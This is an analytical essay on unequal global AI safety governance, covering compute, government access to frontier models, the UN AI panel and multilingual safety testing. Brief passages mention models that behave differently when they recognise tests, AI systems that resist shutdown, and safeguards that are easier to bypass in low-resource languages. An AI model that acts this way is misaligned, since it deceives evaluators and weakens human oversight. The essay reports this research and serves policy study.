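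Counts of which countries have AI chips are less precise than they look. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes a method, developed with Oxford researchers, that records where the big public cloud companies offer each kind of AI chip but not how many chips they have there. A country with one small cluster therefore counts the same as one with a hundred thousand chips, and a country whose only AI chips are in a university or a private company's building counts as having none.

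The location of the chips matters partly because it affects which governments can regulate AI. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins) examines the idea that a government can do this through the data centres on its territory. It might, for example, require their operators to report very large training runs. A government with no data centres cannot use this method, whatever its views on AI safety.

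Few governments could afford a leading AI supercomputer. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, and its hardware alone cost about $7 billion, roughly the yearly economic output of Barbados. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of the leading system had been doubling every year. However, testing a model takes much less compute than training one, so the expense mainly limits who can build frontier models.

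Data is also unevenly spread. The UN panel found that companies train and optimise models for only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Even models built on dozens of languages perform well in only a few, and recent studies find no sign of the gap closing. Poor internet access makes it harder to collect local data. Okolo and Raji cite figures showing that 37% of people in Africa are online, compared with 67% worldwide.

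A shortage of data is only part of the explanation. The panel reports an estimate that more than 1,000 languages have the digital and data foundations for inclusion in AI systems but remain unserved. These languages seem to be left out because nobody with the money has chosen to do the work. They often also lack test questions and people paid to grade the answers, so a safety institute that wanted to test in them would first have to create its own materials.

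### How governments get early access

A safety institute that wants to test a frontier model before release usually needs the developer's permission. Under a voluntary arrangement, the company decides which version to show, to whom and when. The institute can use its test results to help improve the safeguards, but the company still decides whether to release the model. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the terms of access as fragmented and says AI companies set them ad hoc for different groups.

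Governments had uneven access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic limited it to about 200 organisations, including the US government, because it had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. Britain's institute tested it. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, talked to Anthropic about how the model worked but had no direct access to it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake up call for Europe’s AI safety apparatus*. Having Europe's largest economy and a place in the Bletchley testing plan was not enough to get Germany direct access.

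Companies also differ in how readily they give regulators access to their models. *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that OpenAI had given the Commission access while EU institutions were still pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos.

Even Britain's access to new models depended on companies' goodwill. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly did not let the British institute test its newer model, Mythos 5.1, before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* could not confirm Anthropic's reasons. The British government replied that it continued to work closely with companies,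 "including Anthropic".

The American government can also overrule a company that is willing to share. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals on national security grounds. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic disabled a less powerful, more widely released version of Mythos. Some early users kept the preview, including the industrial security firm Dragos, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was left without it. About two weeks after the block, Washington let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026).

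OpenAI's limited release of its GPT-5.6 models reportedly came at the US government's request too. *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, argues that such restrictions will not fully stop the technology from spreading. That may be right in the long run, but eventual spread does not help a foreign safety institute that needs access to test a model before its release.

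The European Union has been trying to secure access to AI models by law instead of relying on companies' goodwill. In the spring of 2026, a Commission spokesperson said that once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August, it would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed. ENISA began testing a later model, Mythos 5, in September, after months of talks. The new powers may have helped, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the talks. Few other governments could make a similar threat, because a company can leave a small market far more easily than the EU's.

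### The network of safety institutes

In Seoul, leaders had hoped for an international network on the science of AI safety, and ten members formed one in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. All except Kenya had been in the Bletchley testing plan, as had Germany and Italy, which were now represented only through the EU.

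The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes lists four priorities, including research and testing. Members planned to share the most relevant research results "as appropriate", a qualification much like the one governments had attached to sharing test results at Bletchley. Members also said they hoped countries at all stages of development would share in AI's benefits.

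The network of safety institutes has no single list of tests for all members, and Britain's priorities still differ from Singapore's, but members have run joint tests in several languages. In December 2025, after Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that Britain had become the network's coordinator.

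The network's new name omits "safety", but its stated purpose matters more. The UK government described the aim as building internationally recognised ways to measure "the capabilities of advanced AI", which is suited to assessing model risk. If standards bodies adopt the network's methods, countries outside it will probably receive a well-developed way to measure what models can do but little help with deployment risk.

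Kenya is the network's only African member and its only lower- or middle-income country. Membership gives its officials a place in technical discussions, which Nigeria and Rwanda, the other African signatories at Bletchley, do not have. It does not automatically entitle them to see unreleased models, because companies arrange access with each government separately. The December announcement gave a specific role only to Britain. Kenya can use its membership to argue for other kinds of test, but little public evidence so far shows how much it has changed the network's priorities.

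The network's ten members did not include India or China, although India has its own safety institute. Membership reflects political relationships as well as technical ability.

### How tests become evidence

Governments learn of test results largely through expert reports, which depend heavily on developers. The UN panel's report, for example, cites Anthropic's technical report on Mythos and the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The panel warned against relying on developers' own tests, but it had few independent sources on what the newest models could do, so it also had to use the companies' documents.

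The evidence about AI's effects on people is also unbalanced. The panel found that most of it comes from high-income, English-speaking settings, and that economic studies favour large firms and formal jobs. If an AI system rejects a market trader's loan application, neither kind of research is likely to include the case. An expert panel can look for such cases, but it can summarise only existing studies.

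Yet outsiders can get evidence into these reports. The panel also cites the study of Tigrinya medical translation by Nigatu and colleagues, in the same report as the findings about AI systems that resist being shut down. The researchers needed neither an agreement with Google nor access to an unreleased model.

### What a country can learn by paying for access

A health ministry in a country without a safety institute might want its hospitals to use a foreign AI model to translate discharge instructions. It can buy the same access as any business, sending text to the company's servers and paying for each request. That access would be enough to repeat the Tigrinya study in the local language, to send the same sentence many times and see whether the translation changes, and to ask medical questions in both English and the local language and compare the answers.

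The ministry could check the safeguards too. According to the UN panel, models produce unsafe outputs more readily in low-resource languages than in English, and safeguards may not fit the ways people misuse models locally. The panel's example is a scam in East Africa that uses a local language and a mobile money service. A local tester would recognise that scam much more easily than a tester in London would. Sending a model a few thousand requests would probably cost much less than paying people to grade the answers.

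A test of 500 sentences could easily miss rare errors. If the model makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 sentences, the chance that the test contains none is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61%. If the ministry's hospitals then translated 100,000 sentences a year, they would get about 100 dangerous mistakes. The developer could search its records of a vast number of real conversations for such errors, which an outside customer usually cannot do.

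Paid access also comes too late for some purposes. The ministry can start testing only once the model is on sale, when patients may already be using it on their phones. An institute with early access can report a problem while the company is still deciding what to release.

The ministry would also have trouble testing what the model can do without its safeguards. If it asks how to grow a pathogen and the model refuses, the ministry learns only that the safeguard worked that time, not whether the model contains the information or how easily a determined person could extract it. Finding out takes specialists in biology and computer security, and preferably a version of the model without the safeguards. Repeated questions of this kind might also get an ordinary customer's account suspended.

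Some tests require access to a model's internal workings. The UN panel warns that models may recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently. One response is to train a separate program to predict whether a model is being honest from its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Customers who pay for each request see only the answers. Outsiders can run such a test on a closed model, whose developer keeps its internal workings private, only if the developer gives them deeper access.

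Finally, the company can change or withdraw the model after the ministry has tested it. A foreign ministry that had tested the wider release of Mythos in early June 2026 would have had useful results but lost access to the model by the middle of the month.

An open-weight model, which anyone can download, avoids several of these problems. Nobody can revoke it, patient data can stay in the country, and researchers can examine the model's internals. But the ministry would need engineers and enough chips to run it, perhaps through a compute centre shared with neighbouring countries. The model's safeguards are also easier to remove.

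The risks that paid access cannot reveal are therefore mostly model risks, while many of those it can reveal are deployment risks. A few skilled people with time to check can find out whether a translation system confuses antibiotics with insecticide, even in a country with no frontier company or early-access agreement. The concentration of compute is a good explanation for why so few governments test for dangerous capabilities, but a much weaker one for why so few test the systems their own hospitals use.

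### Is computing power really the cause?

Britain has more influence on AI safety than its computing power would suggest. Pilz and colleagues describe Britain, Germany and Japan, all once important in supercomputing, as marginal in AI supercomputers. Yet Britain hosted the first summit, set up one of the first safety institutes and now coordinates their network. It had moved early, built a capable public team and persuaded companies to cooperate. Singapore, which has no frontier developer, has been in the inner group since the Bletchley summit. Kenya joined the network with far less compute than either country.

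Having the resources does not guarantee a place either. China is second in compute and in notable models, but it was not in the Bletchley testing plan and is not in the network. The United Arab Emirates has companies that train large models, but it is not a member either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Yet Taiwan's government signed neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul texts, surely because of its disputed diplomatic status.

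The UN panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to judge frontier models. Computing infrastructure is also uneven among advanced economies. In a 2023 pilot study, the OECD found that 13 of its members hosted public cloud compute suitable for training advanced AI, and four more had chips suitable only for running it. The other 21 hosted no public cloud AI compute, although some may have had private or government machines, which the study did not cover.

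These cases suggest that skilled staff, diplomatic ties and legal powers matter at least as much as chips. The EU illustrates the importance of legal powers. In March 2025, its known AI supercomputers had about a seventeenth as much computing power as those in the United States, but Okolo and Raji describe how EU rules spread to other countries, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. Companies that want to sell in a large market have to follow its laws, and other governments often copy those laws.

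A supporter of the four-step explanation could reply that staff and compute are hard to separate. Companies with huge data centres pay high salaries and offer researchers equipment that no university in Nairobi or Bridgetown can match. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI research talent moves abroad. Compute may therefore indirectly weaken a government's ability to test AI, by drawing away the people it would need to hire. This seems plausible and would also help explain why advanced economies struggle to staff their institutes.

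The institutes' tests cannot have produced the definition of AI safety as misuse and loss of control, because Britain chose that focus for the Bletchley summit in 2023, before it had launched its institute and before governments had a body of test results to cite. The frontier companies may have influenced the choice in other ways, since they were prominent guests and Britain regarded them as the source of the risk. The tests can help to keep the definition in place, because each year the institutes add to what governments know about weapons and cyberattacks, while far fewer people are paid to find out what happens when a clinic uses a model in Tigrinya.

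## Which countries were absent, and the turn to the United Nations, 2024 to 2025

Few governments belong to the network of safety institutes, and most had no part in earlier international agreements on AI either. In September 2024, a UN advisory body of 39 people from 33 countries, which the Secretary-General had convened the year before, published *Governing AI for Humanity*. The report examined seven international initiatives on AI and found that seven of the UN's 193 member states had taken part in all of them and 118 in none.

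### How the advisory body counted

The seven initiatives were the 2019 OECD principles, the 2019 G20 principles, a 2022 declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministers' statement, and the drafting from 2022 to 2024 of the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights. A country counted as taking part if it endorsed the text or, for the treaty, joined the drafting group.

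The advisory body chose prominent non-UN initiatives that spanned several regions, which ruled out purely African, European or Southeast Asian agreements. It also did not count member countries as participants when only the European Union or the African Union had taken part.

| UN regional group | Countries | In none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
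| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others, including the United States, Canada and Australia | 29 | 0 |

The seven countries that took part in all seven initiatives are the members of the G7. One of the initiatives was a G7 statement, so no other country could have taken part in all seven. Two other countries missed only that statement, so without it nine countries would have taken part in every initiative.

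The figure of 118 doesn't depend on the G7 statement, and it obscures the absence of Caribbean states from all seven initiatives. Eight countries in Latin America and the Caribbean had joined at least one. Okolo and Raji list exactly eight from the region that support the OECD principles, all of them in Latin America: Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico as members, and Argentina, Brazil, Peru and Uruguay as outside adherents. In Africa, the six countries that had joined at least one initiative include Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa.

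Some of the 118 countries had AI industries. Nine were among the top 60 AI nations, according to slides on the report from the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence.

The UN's AI Advisory Body left UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions out of its count of countries taking part in seven initiatives. Adding UNESCO's text as an eighth initiative reduces the number of countries in none from 118 to zero, because the few UN members outside UNESCO in 2021, such as the United States and Israel, had all joined at least one of the other seven. It also reduces the number of countries in all of them from seven to six, unless the American return to UNESCO in 2023 counts as an endorsement.

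A critic of the summits can truthfully say that 118 countries had no part in these initiatives, but a defender can reply that practically every country had already agreed on the ethics of AI. The choice of sample also suited the advisory body, which the UN created and which later recommended a larger role for the UN. I would still not dismiss the figure of 118, because the UNESCO text led to no tests of frontier models, and the plan for testing them came from a meeting that these countries did not attend.

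### Who the Global Index for AI Safety includes

A second count, the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), covers far fewer countries, rating only 40. It comes from a Beijing group led by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The index tracks five forms of government participation: the Bletchley and Seoul texts, two texts on military AI from 2023 and 2024, and the first meeting of the network of safety institutes. Britain, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States had all five.

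The index is a poor guide to who was absent, because South Africa is the only African country of the 40 it rates. Kenya signed at both summits and joined the network, but the index does not include it. Participation also counts towards a country's "readiness" score, so a government that Britain did not invite to Bletchley looks less prepared for AI risks partly for that reason.

Belgium, Denmark, Finland and Sweden also count as absent from Bletchley and Seoul. Unlike Barbados, though, these rich countries had an indirect voice, because the EU signed both texts and all four have a say in what it does.

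### Four kinds of exclusion

A list of signatories is a poor measure of influence, and people use "exclusion" to describe at least four different problems. The most obvious is not being invited, which kept every Caribbean and Pacific island state out of the Bletchley summit.

Other governments are invited to join only after the text has been written. Okolo and Raji object to countries joining only on the sidelines of meetings or signing agreements that others have drafted. Egypt, for example, could adhere to the OECD principles but is not a member of the OECD. The G7's Hiroshima Process and the Council of Europe treaty are also open to other countries, but the advisory body doubted that this would make them representative quickly enough. Helping to draft an agreement does not guarantee that a country will agree to it. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council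 of Europe treaty, but none of them had signed it by July 2025.

A government may also have a seat but lack the staff to make use of it. *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026) describes AI talks scattered across many forums with overlapping agendas. Danish works at the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, and wants money and training so that those countries' delegates can take part properly. The UN's own documents add to the work. The advisory body found 29 documents on AI from the UN and related organisations, and another 27 legal and policy texts that might apply to AI. A ministry with two people working on digital policy could hardly read them all, let alone take part in negotiating new ones.

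A government may not speak for the people whom AI harms. Uganda's delegates represent a state whose facial recognition cameras worry local activists. Ethiopia's federal government, which holds the country's UN seat, fought a war from 2020 to 2022 in Tigray, where most of the country's Tigrinya speakers live. Giving governments more seats would not necessarily help the Ugandan activists or the Tigrinya speakers.

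These problems need different remedies. Inviting more countries is easy for the host, and sharing drafts earlier mostly takes time. Training staff takes years and a budget, and people at odds with their own government need a way to be heard without it, such as places for civil society. At the UN, every state has a seat and can negotiate over the drafts, but that does much less for understaffed ministries or for people whose government ignores them.

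### Two resolutions and a compact

China had been arguing for a UN role in AI governance since before the first summit. In October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley, President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. It called for equal rights for all countries to develop and use AI, a stronger voice for developing countries, and discussions within the UN on a possible international institution. It also opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, which was evidently a complaint about American policy.

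The United States nevertheless led the drafting of the first General Assembly resolution devoted to AI, resolution 78/265, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. The resolution covered "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development and described such systems as reliable, explainable, inclusive and respectful of human rights, among other things. This description is close to the broad meaning of AI safety, and the United States was also a leading member of the inner group at Bletchley. The Assembly also asked states not to use AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law.

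China led the next resolution, 78/311, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024, also without a vote. It dealt with capacity-building, meaning the skills, infrastructure and technology that countries need to develop and use AI. As Danish notes, it stressed that cooperation on capacity-building should fully consider developing countries' own needs, policies and priorities. It also called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, which matters to China because it faces American limits on chip exports.

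Both resolutions cover the gap between rich and poor countries, but the American one puts more weight on human rights and how AI systems should behave, while the Chinese one puts more on who gets the technology. Developing countries could support both, and had reason to. Neither resolution was binding or set out a test for AI models.

In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, at a UN summit in New York. They promised a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it, two of the advisory body's seven recommendations. The advisory body had also wanted a global fund, and estimated that AI capacity-building needed $350 million to $1 billion a year. In the Compact, the leaders only asked the Secretary-General to develop options for voluntary financing.

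Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore was the advisory body's principal researcher. In *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), he recalls that governments at the summit had "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious.

### What resolution 79/325 created

Governments then negotiated the details for almost a year, in talks led by Spain and Costa Rica. They agreed on resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which covers the panel and the dialogue. The resolution was more modest than the advisory body's plan, and UN General Assembly records show that it passed without a vote on 26 August 2025.

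| Subject | Advisory body's proposal, 2024 | Resolution 79/325, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's reports | Annual report, quarterly digests, extra reports on emerging issues | One annual summary report, with thematic briefs as needed |
| Dialogue | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
| Serious AI incidents | States share them voluntarily | Not among the listed topics |
| Support staff | A new AI office in the UN Secretariat | Existing UN staff and resources |

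The negotiators also excluded military AI from the panel and the dialogue. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), from June, mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Compact. By the fourth revision, in July, the text expressly limited the panel and the dialogue to non-military matters, and the final resolution kept that limit. Yet the advisory body had named the use of AI in armed conflict as one of several subjects that mattered to some regions but rarely reached the agendas of major initiatives. The panel is free to examine others on that list, including access to computing power, training data and discrimination against marginalised groups.

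The dialogue alternates between Geneva, where it first met in July 2026, and New York. Its topics include safe and trustworthy AI, human rights, open models, gaps in capacity, the cultural and linguistic effects of AI, and compatibility between countries' rules. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary of each session. A summary is easier to produce than a text that all governments must approve, but it does not bind any government. In 2027 the co-chairs must also seek "common understandings" among governments for a wider review of the Compact. At that review, the Assembly may decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue.

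### How the panel's members are chosen, and where they come from

The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General issues an open call and recommends a list of candidates to the Assembly, which appoints the members. The criteria are expertise, a mix of disciplines, and a balance of regions and genders. Governments may nominate candidates, but no more than two members can share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest.

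The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the first panel, according to the Philippine Inquirer.

The United Nations panel's July 2026 report lists eight African members, from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. Four come from Latin America and the Caribbean, including Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a country of about 50,000 people. China, Germany and the United States have two each. By comparison, only three African countries nominate anyone to the panel that advises on the *International AI Safety Report*, and no Caribbean country does.

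At least seven of the panel's members come from countries that had joined none of the advisory body's seven initiatives: Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Ethiopia, Iran, Pakistan, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Uganda. They make up roughly a fifth of the panel, while such countries make up about three-fifths of the UN's membership.

Nationality is also an imperfect measure of whose experience a member brings. Ottley teaches at a university in the United States, and Rita Orji, the Nigerian member, teaches at one in Canada. They may know both settings well, but their careers also reflect the movement of researchers to rich countries that Okolo and Raji describe.

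### Objections to the UN route

The UN moved more slowly than the summits. Its advisory body recommended a panel in September 2024, and the panel's first report appeared 22 months later. The summits' scientific report took about six months from its commissioning at Bletchley to its interim version. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would have doubled three to five times in those 22 months.

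But the scientists caused little of that delay. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026, and they published in July. Most of the time went on deciding the panel's powers and membership, questions Britain had largely settled for its own summit by choosing the guests. Part of the delay therefore came from letting every government negotiate.

Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* raises a different objection, arguing that it is too early to consolidate AI governance and that many separate efforts suit a fast-changing technology better. This argument is stronger against a single world regulator than against the panel and dialogue the UN set up, which replace nothing. The advisory body itself accepted that the UN need not perform every function. Separate efforts also work best for governments with the resources to follow them.

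The objection that the panel lacks access to models is harder to answer. Under Resolution 79/325, the panel is to analyse existing research, but it has no right to test models or see results that companies and safety institutes keep private. Chesterman points out that private firms make many of the most important decisions about frontier AI, including what to build and when to release it. In the Compact, governments commit to making their digital laws comply with human rights law, but only "call on" companies to respect human rights.

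Like the UN, the *International AI Safety Report* does no testing. But most UN members have no safety institute of their own to do it. Working through the UN let them help interpret the evidence but gave them no new way to produce it.

The United States objected on political grounds in February 2026, when it forced a vote on the panel's members. Its delegate called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Inquirer reported that the United States also refused to cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments could influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent.

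In the UN General Assembly, a government that jails its critics has the same vote as any other, and it might prefer a definition of safety that includes protecting the state from dissent. China also has an interest in moving the discussion to the UN, where it often works with the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a report for the World Internet Conference, makes a detailed case for a system centred on the UN. Its contributors come mostly from Chinese institutions.

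However, the panel has no authority that anyone could cede, because its reports may not prescribe policy and its members do not represent governments. The smaller forums also included authoritarian states. China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all signed the Bletchley Declaration. The advisory body conceded that the UN was "far from perfect" but argued that its inclusiveness and its basis in human rights law gave it legitimacy that other forums lacked.

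The complaint about selection is more persuasive. Ukraine abstained over one member, a Russian nominee who it said held a senior position at a state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not vote against one without voting against them all. Britain supported the panel but urged it to publish its rules for using evidence and handling disagreements.

The vote also showed the limits of giving every state a seat, since 72 of the 193 member states did not take part. A shortage of staff could well be one reason. Resolution 79/325 offers little help with that. It encourages governments, companies and foundations to pay for delegates from developing countries to travel to the meetings, provided the donors make their contributions public. A small state's attendance may therefore depend on a donor, and nothing in the resolution prevents that donor from being an AI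 company.

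## Whether safety tests hold in other languages and places

Most governments have no institute that can test frontier models, so they rely on results from elsewhere, mostly from tests in English. A model that passed in English may behave differently when a nurse in Asmara or a trader in Colombo uses it, and several evaluations since 2023 have found such differences. They provide much less evidence about how large the differences are in ordinary use, and some of the most quoted findings are worded more strongly than their evidence supports.

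### Why a result in English may not carry over

A language model learns from text, and most languages have little of it. *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (2025), a survey of the field, found that most studies of Tigrinya machine translation used fewer than 20,000 pairs of matching sentences for training. Developers of systems for English and French can use many millions. The Tigrinya systems still often mistranslated text or left parts of it out. An omission can be harder to notice than a wrong word, because the remaining text may read well.

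According to *Low-Resource English-Tigrinya MT* (2025), the shortage exists because matched text is expensive to produce and companies have little commercial incentive to pay for it in languages like Tigrinya.

The way models process text makes the problem worse. A model first splits text into short pieces, called tokens, from a fixed list that mostly reflects the languages in its training data. A common English word is often a single token, while a word in the script that Tigrinya and Amharic share may break into many. The model then has to infer the meaning from fragments, and the user pays more for the same sentence because companies usually charge by the token.

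In safety training, which comes later, developers give the model examples of harmful requests with suitable responses, and people or other models rate its answers. According to Tattle, an Indian organisation that works on digital safety, most research and practice in this area comes from the Global North and concentrates on English-speaking models and users. Some of this training carries over to other languages because models represent similar meanings in similar ways across languages, but the transfer is incomplete. The *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, in which the UN's innovation network (UNIN) summarises work by the UN scientific panel, reports that people can bypass safety protections more easily in some low-resource languages.

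Testers can also miss a failure because they cannot read the answer. A London team with no Tigrinya speaker might machine-translate the model's answer and grade the English. If the translation system makes the same mistake in both directions, it may turn the Tigrinya for "insecticide" back into "antibiotics", and the wrong answer will look correct.

Ready-made tests would help, but they are scarce too. In *OpenWHO*, Merx, Suominen and colleagues (2025) point to a lack of data for evaluating health translation in low-resource languages. To fill part of the gap, they collected about 27,000 sentences from the World Health Organization's online courses, which professionals had translated into more than 20 languages, nine of them low-resource. Programs that gather training text from the web could not access the courses, so the translations were less likely to be in models' training data.

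### Harms that people recognise everywhere, and harms that are local

A model with perfect Hindi could still fail to recognise an insult that depends on caste. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a team at the Canadian AI company Cohere, separates global harms from local ones. People in almost any country would recognise a global harm, such as instructions for hurting someone, but recognising a local harm takes knowledge of a particular culture or history.

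Native speakers wrote about 900 prompts in each of eight languages (Arabic, English, Filipino, French, Hindi, Russian, Serbian and Spanish) and labelled the harm in each prompt as global or local. The team then used six of the languages to test ways of training a model against both kinds of harm, and reduced both with little loss of general performance. A developer therefore need not choose between the two. But someone has to write the local examples first, and none of the eight languages is native to sub-Saharan Africa.

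Local harms can also occur in English. In October 2025, MIT Technology Review gave OpenAI's GPT-5 105 English sentences about caste in India. Each had a blank to fill with either "Brahmin", a group at the top of the traditional Hindu hierarchy, or "Dalit", the people at the bottom. GPT-5 chose the stereotypical answer in 80 of them, for example by making the sewage cleaner a Dalit. OpenAI's older model GPT-4o had often refused to complete such sentences. GPT-5 improved on it in most other respects, but not in this one. A tester who knew nothing about caste could have read all 105 answers without seeing a problem.

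Segun and colleagues report that deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened ethnic conflict in Ethiopia during the Tigray war. Words that incite violence may be nicknames or historical references that look harmless to an outsider. A filter trained on American hate speech would probably miss many of them.

This is why Tattle wants each region to draw up its own list of risks, based on its history, languages and culture, instead of translating an existing list. Tattle also asks whether developers can adjust a model built in the Global North to make it safe for places that had no influence on its design. It argues that adding more varied data leaves the model's original biases in place, and that removing them would mean starting again, which companies will not pay for. Tattle offers no test results for that claim, and the Cohere experiment counts somewhat against it, because it suggests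 that developers can make a model safe for these places by adjusting it, at least partly.

### What the main evaluations found

*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2024), one of the first broad comparisons, tested four models, including ChatGPT, in ten languages with a new set of prompts covering 14 kinds of safety problem. All four produced significantly more unsafe answers in the other languages than in English. Adding instructions that drew ChatGPT's attention to safety cut the share of unsafe answers to non-English prompts from 19.1% to 9.7%. So part of the problem was that the model did not apply knowledge it already had, which is easier to fix than missing knowledge.

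In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates digital services, ran a red-teaming challenge with Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. The 54 people who took part in person came from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam, and many were experts in culture or language, not computing. More than 300 others joined online. Participants tried to get biased answers from four models: Claude from Anthropic, Llama from Meta, Aya from Cohere, and SEA-LION, which a Singaporean government programme built for Southeast Asian languages.

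In the in-person event, about 69% of successful attempts were in regional languages and 31% were in English. These are shares of successes, not success rates, so they don't establish that models are more biased outside English, though people often cite them as evidence of this and it may well be true. If participants also made 69% of all their attempts in regional languages, the success rate would be the same as in English. The more useful finding is that people with no technical background could elicit bias in all these settings by asking ordinary questions about their own societies.

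The network of safety institutes, to which Kenya belongs, has also tested models in several languages. In 2025, Singapore's institute led a joint test of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. Human graders and an AI model judged the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI judge both varied with the language and the type of harm.

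All five subjects are global harms. The exercise could therefore show whether a model that refuses to help with a burglary in English also refuses in Kiswahili, but not whether it would repeat a slur against one of Kenya's ethnic groups, because nobody had written a prompt about that. The institutes have shown that this kind of test is feasible. It meets the needs of governments that want a translated version of the existing safety agenda, but does much less for those who object to the agenda itself.

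*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong and colleagues, 2025) fills part of that gap for Southeast Asia. It has 21,640 human-checked samples in eight languages, including material about the region's cultures and sensitivities. It mainly tests safeguard models, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers for harmful content. Both safeguard and general-purpose models did worse on the Southeast Asian texts than on English ones, and they had particular trouble with the cultural material. A company that sells a chatbot in Thailand with a safeguard tested in English may therefore have weaker protection there than the safeguard's published scores suggest.

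More of the work on Africa so far has measured models' knowledge than their safety. For *Bridging the Gap* (Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues, 2025), people translated about a million words of test questions into eight languages, including Amharic, Igbo and Shona. Some of the questions covered clinical knowledge, college medicine and virology. Leading models scored lower in the African languages than in English. The team then trained more than 400 versions of models to see what would help, and extra training in a language raised scores in that language by a modest 5.6% on average. Tuka Alhanai now sits on the UN scientific panel.

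Segun and colleagues have proposed a larger set of tests, in more than 25 African languages, as part of an early warning system. Africa has around 2,000 languages, so these tests would cover only a small share of them, though testing in the 25 most widely spoken would reach a much larger share of the population.

### The evidence behind the UN panel's findings

The United Nations panel's July 2026 report did more than any other document to bring these failures to governments' attention. Besides the antibiotics that became insecticides, it describes Tigrinya translations that turned smallpox into syphilis and gonorrhoea into diabetes. These two errors may be more dangerous in practice, because a patient who reads that the drip contained insecticide will probably ask someone about it, whereas a diagnosis of diabetes is believable.

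All three examples come from Nigatu and colleagues, who tested Google Translate. The panel cited them in a passage on how generative AI performs in different languages, but Google Translate is a dedicated translation service, and a chatbot might do better or worse on the same sentences.

In discussing safeguards, the panel cites two works for its broader statement that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in low-resource languages than in English. The study by Nigatu and colleagues concerns wrong translations, not a model's tendency to produce harmful output. *All Languages Matter* tested four models from 2023 in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Spanish. All ten languages have tens of millions of speakers, and Bengali has more than 200 million. If safeguards weakened even in these languages, they probably weaken further in Tigrinya or Wolof,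 but that is an inference, because the paper tested only widely spoken languages.

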